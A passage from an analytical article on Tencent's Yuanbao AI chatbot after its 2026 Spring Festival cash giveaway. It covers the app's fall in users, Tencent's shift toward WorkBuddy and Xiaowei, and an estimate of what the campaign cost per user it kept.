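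On that basis, Yuanbao gained about 4.4 million monthly users between September 2025 and September 2026, a period that included the giveaway. Doubao gained 247 million and went from about five times Yuanbao's size to eleven times. The proportion of stand-alone AI app users who used Yuanbao fell from about 11% to about 7%. Yuanbao also dropped from third place to fourth, because Qwen grew from about three million users to 158 million.

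### Why the fall from 114 million is only a rough guide

The September figure of 37.33 million is 67% lower than Tencent's 114 million. But Tencent's figure is its own count and the September figure is an outside firm's estimate, so part of the apparent fall could come from the difference in method.

For the holiday peak, Tencent announced more than 50 million daily users, while QuestMobile counted 40.5 million. If the monthly counts differed in the same proportion, QuestMobile's February figure would have been about 92 million, and the fall to September would be about 60%. Nobody has shown that the proportion was the same, but with or without this adjustment, Yuanbao lost well over half of its February audience.

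February was also an unusual starting point, because its total included people who opened the app only to collect a red packet. Comparing one September with the next is fairer, since neither month had a giveaway and both figures probably come from the same firm.

### The people who remained

Those who still used Yuanbao in September used it fairly often. 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位* (2026) reports that they opened it an average of 38.7 times that month, compared with 72 times for Doubao, 26.2 for the chatbot Kimi and fewer than 20 for Qwen. They spent 78.6 minutes in the app over the month, while Doubao's users spent 132.5.

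These averages make an app that has just lost users look better than it should. If people who opened Yuanbao twice a month stop using it, the average rises even though nobody is using it more. In total, people opened Doubao about 21 times as often as Yuanbao.

QuestMobile's text gives no daily figure for Yuanbao in September, but the figures for Doubao and Qwen allow a rough estimate. On 30 September Doubao had 181 million daily users, or 43% of its monthly total, and Qwen had 29 million, or 18%. Yuanbao's users opened their app more often than Qwen's and less often than Doubao's, so its percentage was probably between those two, which would mean 7 million to 16 million daily users. The lower figure would put Yuanbao back at its January level.

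Qwen lost many of its holiday users too. According to Shi and Guo, it peaked at 73.5 million daily users on 7 February, while it was paying for milk tea, and averaged 38 million over the month. On 30 September it had 29 million, about 60% below the peak but still five times its January average of 5.7 million. So Qwen had either kept about a third of the users it gained over the holiday or replaced some of those who left. If Yuanbao had done as well, it would have had about 18 million daily users in September, which is above the high end of the estimate.

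Qwen's early advantage came partly from Alibaba's vouchers, which it extended until 3 March. Morgan Stanley warned at the time that the extension might be inflating Qwen's numbers. Seven months later the vouchers could no longer explain the advantage, although Alibaba was still advertising Qwen heavily in the first half of the year.

### What Tencent said during the year

刺猬公社 reported that Tencent described itself at its January staff meeting as the last to enter AI and still catching up. A person close to Tencent said managers had discussed the holiday campaign many times and agreed to judge it by long-term results.

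On 18 March, a month after Tencent announced Yuanbao's 114 million monthly users, its managers told investors that Yuanbao was concentrating on product-market fit, which means having a product that enough people want for its own sake. Tencent had thus paid to attract a mass audience while it was still working out what those people would want from the app. According to Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Trans): Sees clear opportunity to ramp up AI investment* (2026), the managers were exploring search, speech recognition, images and group chat, and expected to step up Yuanbao considerably once they had deployed a new model, Hunyuan 3.0.

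Tencent's emphasis had changed by the second-quarter results call. AlphaSense's *Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings* summarises the managers as saying that Yuanbao's search and speech functions were improving and that Tencent could reuse them in WorkBuddy, WeChat and its web browser. They also said they were moving money within the AI budget because WorkBuddy was growing quickly.

On the third-quarter call on 18 November, Lau said Yuanbao had not been as successful as Tencent expected and that the company had substantially reduced its spending on the app. TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026) adds that Yuanbao's focus had moved from expanding its user base to improving what the app could do. Lau was speaking of the whole investment in Yuanbao, and the reports of the call do not quote him on the red packets specifically. But the giveaway was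 the most visible attempt to expand the user base, which was no longer Tencent's focus.

### Why people left

Yuanbao's daily users fell sharply in late February, and its monthly users fell by a quarter between June and September. Some explanations fit one decline better than the other.

The end of the cash draws best explains the first fall in users. People stopped opening the app within days of the last draws, too soon for a change in the product or in Tencent's strategy to have driven them away. The time each person spent in the app also fell during the campaign, which supports this explanation. The end of the holiday must have contributed too, because people had less use for greeting pictures. But Doubao had also given out cash and made greetings, and it kept part of its gain, which suggests that an app can keep some of the people cash brings in, though they are likely to leave, if it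 gives them a reason to stay.

The money can't explain the summer. Anyone who took the cash in February and never came back was already missing from June's total.

A weaker model may explain why newcomers were unimpressed. Hunyuan 3.0 was still in internal testing when the campaign ended. In AllMind's transcript of the March call, *Q4 2025 Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings Call*, Lau conceded that Tencent was "not the first mover" in language models and described the new version as a bigger advance than the previous one had been. Tencent had therefore shown its assistant to tens of millions of people shortly before a major improvement. But Yuanbao had also offered DeepSeek's model since early 2025, so its users were not limited to Hunyuan.

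Later events make it less likely that the model was the main cause. Tencent released a preview of Hunyuan 3 in April, the full version in July and a preview of Hunyuan 4 at the end of August (卫夕指北, 2026, *小微日活3000万*). Yuanbao lost a quarter of its monthly users that summer. People who had deleted the app might not have noticed that it had improved, but those still using it in June could easily have noticed. DeepSeek, which became famous for its model, also had 15% fewer monthly users in September than a year earlier.

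The NetEase commentary puts more weight on Yuanbao's lack of a purpose of its own, which would give people little reason to open the app once Tencent stopped promoting it. Many people already had Doubao, which could answer the same questions, and Qwen could order food. Yuanbao Pai was the feature that rivals lacked, and Tencent kept working on it after the holiday. DoNews reported in March that people could now use it on a computer and add OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, to their groups. Neither addition seems to have brought back a large audience.

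This explanation fits both falls, but it is hard to test because almost no chatbot can do something the others can't. Doubao has the largest audience but no obvious exclusive task. Qwen does have one, yet its users open it only half as often as Yuanbao's users open Yuanbao. People may return every week or two to order through an AI without using it daily. A more accurate explanation is that Yuanbao gave Doubao's users too little reason to switch.

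The drop in users over the summer is consistent with reduced promotion. Tencent advertised Yuanbao heavily in the first half of 2026. 杨 (2026) reports in *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* that the app accounted for 32.8% of display advertising by the ten largest AI advertisers, second to Qwen's 35.9%. Some of this advertising presumably supported the giveaway, but it may also have kept monthly users near 50 million in June by prompting lapsed users to open the app once before forgetting it again.

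Tencent's spending on sales and promotion then grew more slowly. It was 44% higher than a year earlier in the first quarter, 26% higher in the second and, as 卫夕指北 calculates, only 6% higher in the third. These figures cover the whole company, including games, and Tencent has not said exactly when it cut Yuanbao's share. Still, the slowdown came around the same time as the fall in Yuanbao's monthly users, which was much faster than at Qwen and DeepSeek. Those two apps each lost about 5% between QuestMobile's count in late spring and September.

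Advertising does not explain the gap between Yuanbao and its rivals. Qwen had only a slightly larger share of the advertising than Yuanbao but ended up with four times as many monthly users. Doubao had at most 31% of the advertising, since Qwen and Yuanbao had the rest.

Tencent's shift to other products came too late to cause the first drop in users, since it launched WorkBuddy only in March. The shift may have worsened the second drop by drawing money and attention away from Yuanbao. But the loss of users probably also encouraged the shift, because a company is more willing to move money out of a product that is already losing users.

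### Which February warnings came true

On the third day of the giveaway, Sun (2026) gave the bluntest warning, predicting in *Even a 1 Billion Yuan in Red‑packet Giveaway Can't Buy an AI* that users would leave on the day the red packets ran out. The prediction was very nearly right for daily use.

Sun's reasoning has held up less well. The essay argued that the most intelligent model wins and that promoting any other is a waste, just as Google's Chrome overtook Internet Explorer even though Microsoft included Internet Explorer in Windows. But intelligence alone doesn't easily explain the success of Tencent's WorkBuddy, which runs other companies' models alongside Tencent's. Sun also doubted that a place on WeChat's menu could rescue a mediocre assistant. Xiaowei has since become a partial counterexample, because millions of people use it even though Tencent deliberately made it less capable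 than the strongest assistants.

John Choi, an analyst at the brokerage Daiwa, said in an article on MoonFox's website that retention would be the main thing to watch after the brief rise in downloads. He added that a company's other services mattered as much as its model in keeping users. The first point is a useful caution against reading too much into the app-store charts. The second fits Qwen, which had the support of Alibaba's shopping services. Tencent had WeChat, but Yuanbao remained a separate app.

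Ma Jinnan's doubts about Yuanbao Pai also look justified, at least in that the groups did not keep the holiday audience. Citi's more hopeful idea, that a week or more of frequent use could make people depend on an assistant, did not prove true for Yuanbao. The campaign lasted long enough, but users could finish many of its tasks without finding a use for the AI.

### WorkBuddy, the assistant that people pay for

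WorkBuddy is an AI agent, a program that uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. For a market report, an agent can search for the material, put the numbers in a spreadsheet and make the slides, rather than just explain how to write the report as a chatbot might. Users can give WorkBuddy instructions from WeChat while it works on their computer.

Lau told investors in November that WorkBuddy had more than ten million daily users and that 60 of China's 100 largest companies were customers. Its revenue over the previous seven days was equivalent to more than 500 million dollars a year. 卫夕指北 points out that revenue may have been unusually high that week because it fell close to the end of a free offer and the release of a new model. The figure also doesn't subtract costs, which include payments for some of the outside models WorkBuddy uses.

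An independent count supports the claim that many people use WorkBuddy. QuestMobile counted 32.35 million monthly users in September, six months after WorkBuddy's launch, which is close to Yuanbao's 37.33 million. WorkBuddy has a strong competitor in ByteDance's Doubao Work, whose eight million daily users were announced three minutes before Tencent's November call began, according to *腾讯不能只有WorkBuddy* (降噪NoNoise, 2026).

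WorkBuddy replaced Yuanbao in Tencent's plans, but less so in people's daily lives, since someone who asked Yuanbao about a recipe or a child's homework has little need for an agent that edits spreadsheets. A company, however, can work out how many hours WorkBuddy saves and what that time is worth, and has a reason to keep it once employees have built their routines around it. According to the NetEase commentary, this made WorkBuddy more attractive to Tencent's managers, because Yuanbao had attracted users without evidence that it could earn much revenue.

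### Xiaowei and the use of WeChat

Xiaowei is closer to what Yuanbao was meant to be, an everyday assistant for the general public. WeChat began testing it with some users in June, and by November people could reach it from more than 30 places in WeChat, including Moments and official accounts. By then it had 30 million daily users, about 2% of WeChat's users but roughly four times as many as Yuanbao had each day in January.

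The comparison favours Xiaowei somewhat. Tencent counts the people who interact with it, and someone reading an article in WeChat can do that with a tap, which takes less intention than opening a separate app. The 30 million figure also comes from Tencent itself, while the January figure for Yuanbao comes from QuestMobile.

Even so, Tencent seems, judging by Xiaowei, to have been using WeChat's reach awkwardly. The giveaway used WeChat to send people to a separate app, Yuanbao. They had to install it, learn what it was for and remember it the next time they had a question, while WeChat's own rules limited how often anyone could remind them. Xiaowei is already in WeChat when they have a question. WeChat's payment service had the same advantage in 2015, because people who received a red packet could open it without leaving WeChat.

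WeChat can get people to try another app, as Yuanbao's five days at the top of Apple's chart showed, but it seems unable to make them return to that app once they are back in their chats. If Tencent's real aim was to keep people from taking their questions to Doubao, an assistant inside WeChat is also a more direct way to do that.

Xiaowei, the assistant Tencent is building into WeChat, has 1.4 billion possible users, so Tencent has to keep each answer cheap and runs it on a small model made for WeChat. Lau said Xiaowei was intentionally weaker than Meta's assistant, Muse, and expected it to catch up within 12 to 18 months. 降噪NoNoise adds that Xiaowei cannot freely use WeChat's data on people's friends and payments, so Tencent still has to work out the permissions and protect users' privacy.

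### A smaller role for Yuanbao

Tencent now wants Yuanbao to help people find information and make decisions, leaving office work to WorkBuddy and tasks within WeChat to Xiaowei. Notes from a management speech, published in November, describe Yuanbao as an adviser to each person. A month earlier, a technology chief at Tencent's cloud business said it would become a personal assistant for specialist fields.

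There is a reasonable case for this. People are moving from search engines to chatbots, and QuestMobile found that the average user of a search app opened it 22% less often than a year earlier. Yuanbao's remaining users open it more than once a day on average, so they evidently find it useful. Tencent has also begun offering Yuanbao's AI search to other internet companies. If they adopt it, people could use Yuanbao's technology without installing the app, and the app's user count would matter less.

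Doubao and DeepSeek already fill Yuanbao's new role of answering questions and giving advice, and people open both far more often. As Xiaowei reaches more of WeChat, it may also take simple questions from Yuanbao. Yuanbao will have to give noticeably better answers than assistants people already like or can use without leaving WeChat, and do so with a smaller budget.

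## What did the giveaway cost, and what did the money buy?

The prizes cost Tencent at most 1 billion yuan, or about 0.5% of its revenue for the first quarter of 2026. Yuanbao had roughly 80 million more monthly users in February 2026 than in September 2025, or about 12 yuan per additional user. By September 2026 the gain had shrunk to about 4 million, or some 230 yuan per additional user. Part of that gain might have come without any red packets, but nobody outside Tencent can say how much. There is little evidence that the campaign held back Yuanbao's rivals or brought other lasting benefits.

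### The billion yuan in Tencent's accounts

Tencent did not report the cost of the campaign separately. It probably counted the prizes among its selling and marketing expenses, along with the advertising for its games and other apps. According to Tencent's *Significant Progress in Hy Capabilities and Productivity AI Agents* (2026), those expenses were 11.3 billion yuan in the first quarter, about 3.5 billion yuan (44%) more than a year earlier.

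The giveaway can account for at most 1 billion yuan of that increase. Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) attributes the previous quarter's rise mainly to promoting its AI apps and games, which probably explains most of this quarter's rise too. Besides advertising Yuanbao, Tencent launched WorkBuddy in March and a big new game, *Roco Kingdom: World*, late that month.

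Ma described the red packets as saved marketing money returned to users, which suggests that they replaced other advertising. According to its accounts, Tencent's marketing expenses fell by 24% between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, but by only 13% between the same quarters a year later. If they had fallen by 24% again, Tencent would have spent about 1.4 billion yuan less than it did. One earlier year isn't enough to establish a seasonal pattern, and Tencent also had its new products to promote. But the difference is more than the one billion yuan given away, so the whole giveaway could have come on top of the usual budget.

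The prizes were small beside Tencent's other spending on AI. In the second quarter, Tencent (2026) reported an adjusted operating profit, which excludes certain one-off and non-cash items, of 75.6 billion yuan with its new AI products and 86.1 billion without them. The products therefore lowered profit by 10.5 billion yuan, even after counting any revenue they brought in.

| Quarter | Selling and marketing, billion yuan | Rise on a year earlier | Profit lost to new AI products, billion yuan |
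|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 13.0 | 26% | 7.0 |
| January to March 2026 | 11.3 | 44% | 8.8 |
| April to June 2026 | 11.9 | 26% | 10.5 |
| July to September 2026 | 12.1 | 6% | 15.2 |

The last column covers the Hunyuan models, Yuanbao, WorkBuddy and a few other products, and by the third quarter Tencent had added Xiaowei to the list. The full 1 billion yuan in prizes is about 11% of the 8.8 billion for the quarter when Tencent paid them, and about 3% of the total for the first nine months of 2026.

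Lau had told investors in March to expect higher spending. *Tencent to Double AI Spending* (Zheng, 2026) reported that Tencent spent 18 billion yuan on Hunyuan and Yuanbao in 2025 and planned to more than double its investment in these and other new AI products in 2026. Lau called the money an upfront investment in a foundation rather than a running cost. That description fits spending on a language model better than spending on red packets, because Tencent still has the model after the holiday.

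Tencent's marketing expenses kept rising after the first quarter of 2026, despite the cut to Yuanbao's budget. Year-on-year growth slowed partly because marketing expenses had also risen during 2025, from 7.9 billion yuan in the first quarter to 11.5 billion in the third. Tencent attributed the small rise in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to promoting AI products, including WorkBuddy.

By then most of the AI losses came from research. 卫夕指北 calculates that the new products reduced Tencent's gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of providing its services) by only about 2 billion yuan that quarter. Much of the remaining 13 billion yuan in losses came from developing models and products.

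In November Lau said that even opening Xiaowei to all 1.4 billion WeChat users would cost Tencent less per quarter than Yuanbao had early in the year, according to 卫夕指北. Yuanbao had 114 million monthly users at its February peak, about 8% of that number. Far fewer than 1.4 billion people would actually use Xiaowei, and Tencent runs it on a small model and doesn't have to pay anyone to install it. Lau didn't give the cost of either product, and it is unclear from reports of his remark whether Yuanbao's cost included the red packets.

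### The price of a user

The simplest measure of the campaign's cost is prize money per user, which depends greatly on which users are counted.

| What Tencent got | 1 billion yuan divided by | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A monthly user in February | 114 million | About 9 yuan |
| A monthly user in February above the base of 33 million | 81 million | About 12 yuan |
| A daily user on New Year's Eve above January's level | 33.5 million | About 30 yuan |
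| One more day of use by one person in February | 286 million | About 3.5 yuan |
| A monthly user in September above the base of 33 million | 4.4 million | About 230 yuan |

All five prices are based on Tencent paying out the whole billion yuan, and they exclude advertising, computing and staff. If those had cost another billion, every price would double. The calculations also attribute every user above the starting level to the giveaway, including people who came because of an advertisement or a friend's recommendation.

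The first price is too low to be very useful because it counts Yuanbao's existing users as new ones. The second subtracts the 32.9 million people who used the app in September 2025. A January base would be better, but the published January figure is for daily users. The choice of month makes only a moderate difference. If Yuanbao had already grown to 50 million monthly users by January, the second price would be about 16 yuan.

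That calculation also subtracts an outside firm's count from Tencent's own. Judging by the gap between their daily user figures, an outside count for February might have been nearer 92 million, which would make the result about 17 yuan.

The two prices based on daily use avoid this problem because QuestMobile supplied all the figures. Yuanbao averaged 10.2 million more daily users over the 28 days of February than it did in January. Tencent therefore paid about 3.5 yuan for each day the campaign got one person to open Yuanbao.

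Twelve yuan was close to the going rate for a download. TMTPost's essay describes promoters around 2022 who stood outside offices and universities handing out cups and tissues, and who earned 10 to 20 yuan for each person they persuaded to install an app. Some platforms later offered to pay only for people who opened the app again the next day or logged in seven days in a row. The promoters turned the work down, evidently because they expected few of their recruits to come back.

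### Why the September price is fragile

The 230 yuan is based on a gain of 4.43 million, the difference between 37.33 million and 32.9 million. Because those counts are so close, a small error in either one changes the gain a lot. Parameter gives the earlier count as 32 million, which would lower the price to about 190 yuan. If the gain is off by up to 2 million either way, the price could be anywhere from about 160 to 410 yuan.

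The 230 yuan figure depends even more on the assumption that, without the giveaway, Yuanbao would have stayed at 32.9 million users for a year. The number of people using stand-alone AI apps grew by 82% in that time. If Yuanbao had grown at the same rate without the giveaway, it would have had about 60 million users, far more than it actually had, and the giveaway would have produced no lasting gain.

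But Yuanbao might have lost users without the giveaway. DeepSeek lost 15% of its monthly users over the same year. A similar loss would have left Yuanbao with 28 million, about 9 million fewer than it actually had. On that assumption, the giveaway cost roughly 107 yuan per additional user, though the app's advertising and new features would still account for some of the gain.

Lasting users clearly cost Tencent much more than the February crowd did, but these figures can't show how much more.

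### Users who would have come anyway

An incremental user is someone who would not have come without the payment. Suppose a company spends 120 million yuan on rewards and gets 10 million new users, an apparent cost of 12 yuan each. If 6 million of them would have installed the app within three months anyway, the money brought in only 4 million users at 30 yuan each, 2.5 times the apparent cost. TMTPost's essay uses the same proportions and points out that public reviews of China's big subsidy campaigns have rarely examined how many new users were incremental. They report daily users, app-store rankings and how many people stayed.

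In general, the true cost is the apparent cost divided by the incremental share:

12 yuan ÷ 0.4 = 30 yuan

Retention can make the error much larger. Suppose that after six months, half of the 6 million who would have come anyway are still using the app, but only a tenth of the 4 million who came for the money are. The company has kept 3.4 million people at an apparent cost of 35 yuan each. But it would have kept 3 million of them without the rewards, so it actually spent 300 yuan on each of the other 400,000.

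Something similar probably happened to Yuanbao. Its number of daily users fell so soon after the last draws that most of the users it added in February probably came for the giveaway. Those who stayed until September are more likely to include people who would have tried Yuanbao eventually.

Rewards can also drive people away. TMTPost's essay gives the example of a contented user who is offered 20 yuan to come back and is reminded to check competitors' offers. Yuanbao's links might also have put off people who had not yet tried the app. Someone who got ten a day in a work group could well have decided never to install it, and a count of new users would not include that loss.

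### Testing the effect by withholding the reward

A company can measure the incremental share by withholding the reward from a random sample of eligible people, perhaps 5%, and comparing them with the rest a month or two after the campaign ends. Because the sample is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike. Both live through the same holiday and see the same offers from rivals.

In a hypothetical campaign costing 1 billion yuan, Tencent has 100 million eligible people and withholds the reward from 5 million of them. Two months later, 8% of the rewarded group and 7% of the others use Yuanbao. The rewarded group contains 7.6 million users, at an apparent cost of 132 yuan each. But judging by the group that got no reward, 7% would have used Yuanbao anyway. The reward therefore added only one percentage point, or 950,000 users, at about 1,050 yuan each.

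A company can instead use past growth to estimate how many people would have come without the giveaway. This is easier, but Spring Festival is unlike the weeks before it, and in 2026 four companies were giving away money at once.

The random test works well for a voucher that a company sends to each customer privately. A national giveaway is harder to test this way because everyone hears about it. People who saw their relatives winning money when they weren't might complain or delete the app. The test would then compare rewarded users with disappointed ones, which would make the reward look more effective than it is.

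Sharing would also complicate a test that withheld the reward from some people. If people in the withheld group could still claim packets their friends posted, they would receive the reward, and the two groups would become more alike. If the app refused them, the refusals would spoil the game for others. With 5% of people excluded at random, nearly four in five chat groups of 30 would contain at least one person who could not open a packet. The excluded people would also recruit nobody, so the test would limit the spread of the campaign it was meant to measure.

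Tencent could have excluded whole cities from the giveaway instead of individuals, so that most friends would be in the same group. But WeChat conversations cross city boundaries, and the giveaway took place while millions of people were travelling home.

Managers have their own reasons to avoid such tests. If Tencent judges a team by how many new users it gains, leaving people out would lower the team's score. When companies are competing for market share, giving nothing to 5% of potential users can look like handing them to a competitor. Companies also tend to review a campaign within about a week, which is too early to see who has stayed.

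Even so, TMTPost's essay says that growth teams its writer has worked with routinely test a reward on a small scale before asking for the full budget. Tencent may have done the same before February, but it does not appear to have published any results.

Tencent could also have compared people who won different amounts after the same number of draws, since only chance separated someone who won 10 yuan on the first day from someone who won 0.10 yuan. If the luckier people were no more likely to be using Yuanbao in April, larger prizes did not improve retention. This comparison would not show how many people the campaign attracted, but Tencent could have made it using only its own records, without excluding anyone from the giveaway.

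### Benefits beyond the number of users

Tencent did not mean to judge Yuanbao by profit in the short term. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the company assessed newer AI products by capability and usage, Lin reports in *Tencent’s AI push gets harder to price after muted first quarter*. In November, Lau said Tencent expected usage to turn into revenue and eventually profit, according to TechNode. A campaign that lost money could therefore have been worthwhile if it left Tencent with a better product or a stronger position.

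Publicity is the most plausible of these benefits. Tens of millions of people took part, and many must have learned Yuanbao's name, though some learned it from links they found irritating. Tencent has not published a survey of how many people knew of Yuanbao before and after the campaign. Even if the campaign did make the app better known, most of the newcomers did not keep using it.

The crowds also tested Tencent's computers. Yuanbao drew its largest audience two weeks after the early crash, so the engineers may have learned something useful from the crash. Tencent can simulate heavy traffic for much less than a billion yuan, though a simulation is unlikely to reproduce everything that real users do. Yuanbao has needed little of the extra capacity since, but the experience could help with Xiaowei.

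There is better evidence that Tencent learns from what people do in Yuanbao. Tencent told investors in May that it had put a preview of its Hunyuan 3 model into 131 of its own products, including Yuanbao, and that use of those products provided "valuable feedback". However, Tencent released that preview in April, when most of the holiday visitors had left. The giveaway could have helped with earlier models and with the picture tools, but Tencent has not said it did. Tencent would also have learned less from a billion New Year creations, many of them based on templates, than from the same number of ordinary requests.

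The giveaway may have been aimed partly at investors. A commentator quoted in TMTPost's essay called the season's 4.5 billion yuan of red packets, to some extent, an entry ticket bought for investors to see. If so, Tencent's share price showed no obvious benefit. Zheng reported that by 19 March the shares had fallen more than 14% since the end of 2025, including a 6.8% drop the day after Lau announced the increase in AI spending. Share prices have many causes, so the decline is weak evidence of the red packets' effect.

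The remaining possibility is that the giveaway kept people who played for its red packets from settling on rivals Doubao or Qwen, which would justify the expense even if Yuanbao gained few users. Tencent also couldn't easily forgo a giveaway when Alibaba was offering three times as much.

The figures don't support this explanation, since Doubao and Qwen both grew far more than Yuanbao over the year. No published data can rule out that they would have grown even faster without the giveaway. But people could collect Yuanbao's money and use Doubao on the same day, so taking part did not remove them from ByteDance's audience.

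Keeping market share through subsidies has also been expensive in other Chinese markets. JPMorgan and Morningstar analysts estimated that each additional percentage point of the market cost 8 to 9 billion yuan in the 2025 food-delivery contest, according to TMTPost's essay. When the subsidies stopped, the companies lost the share they had gained.
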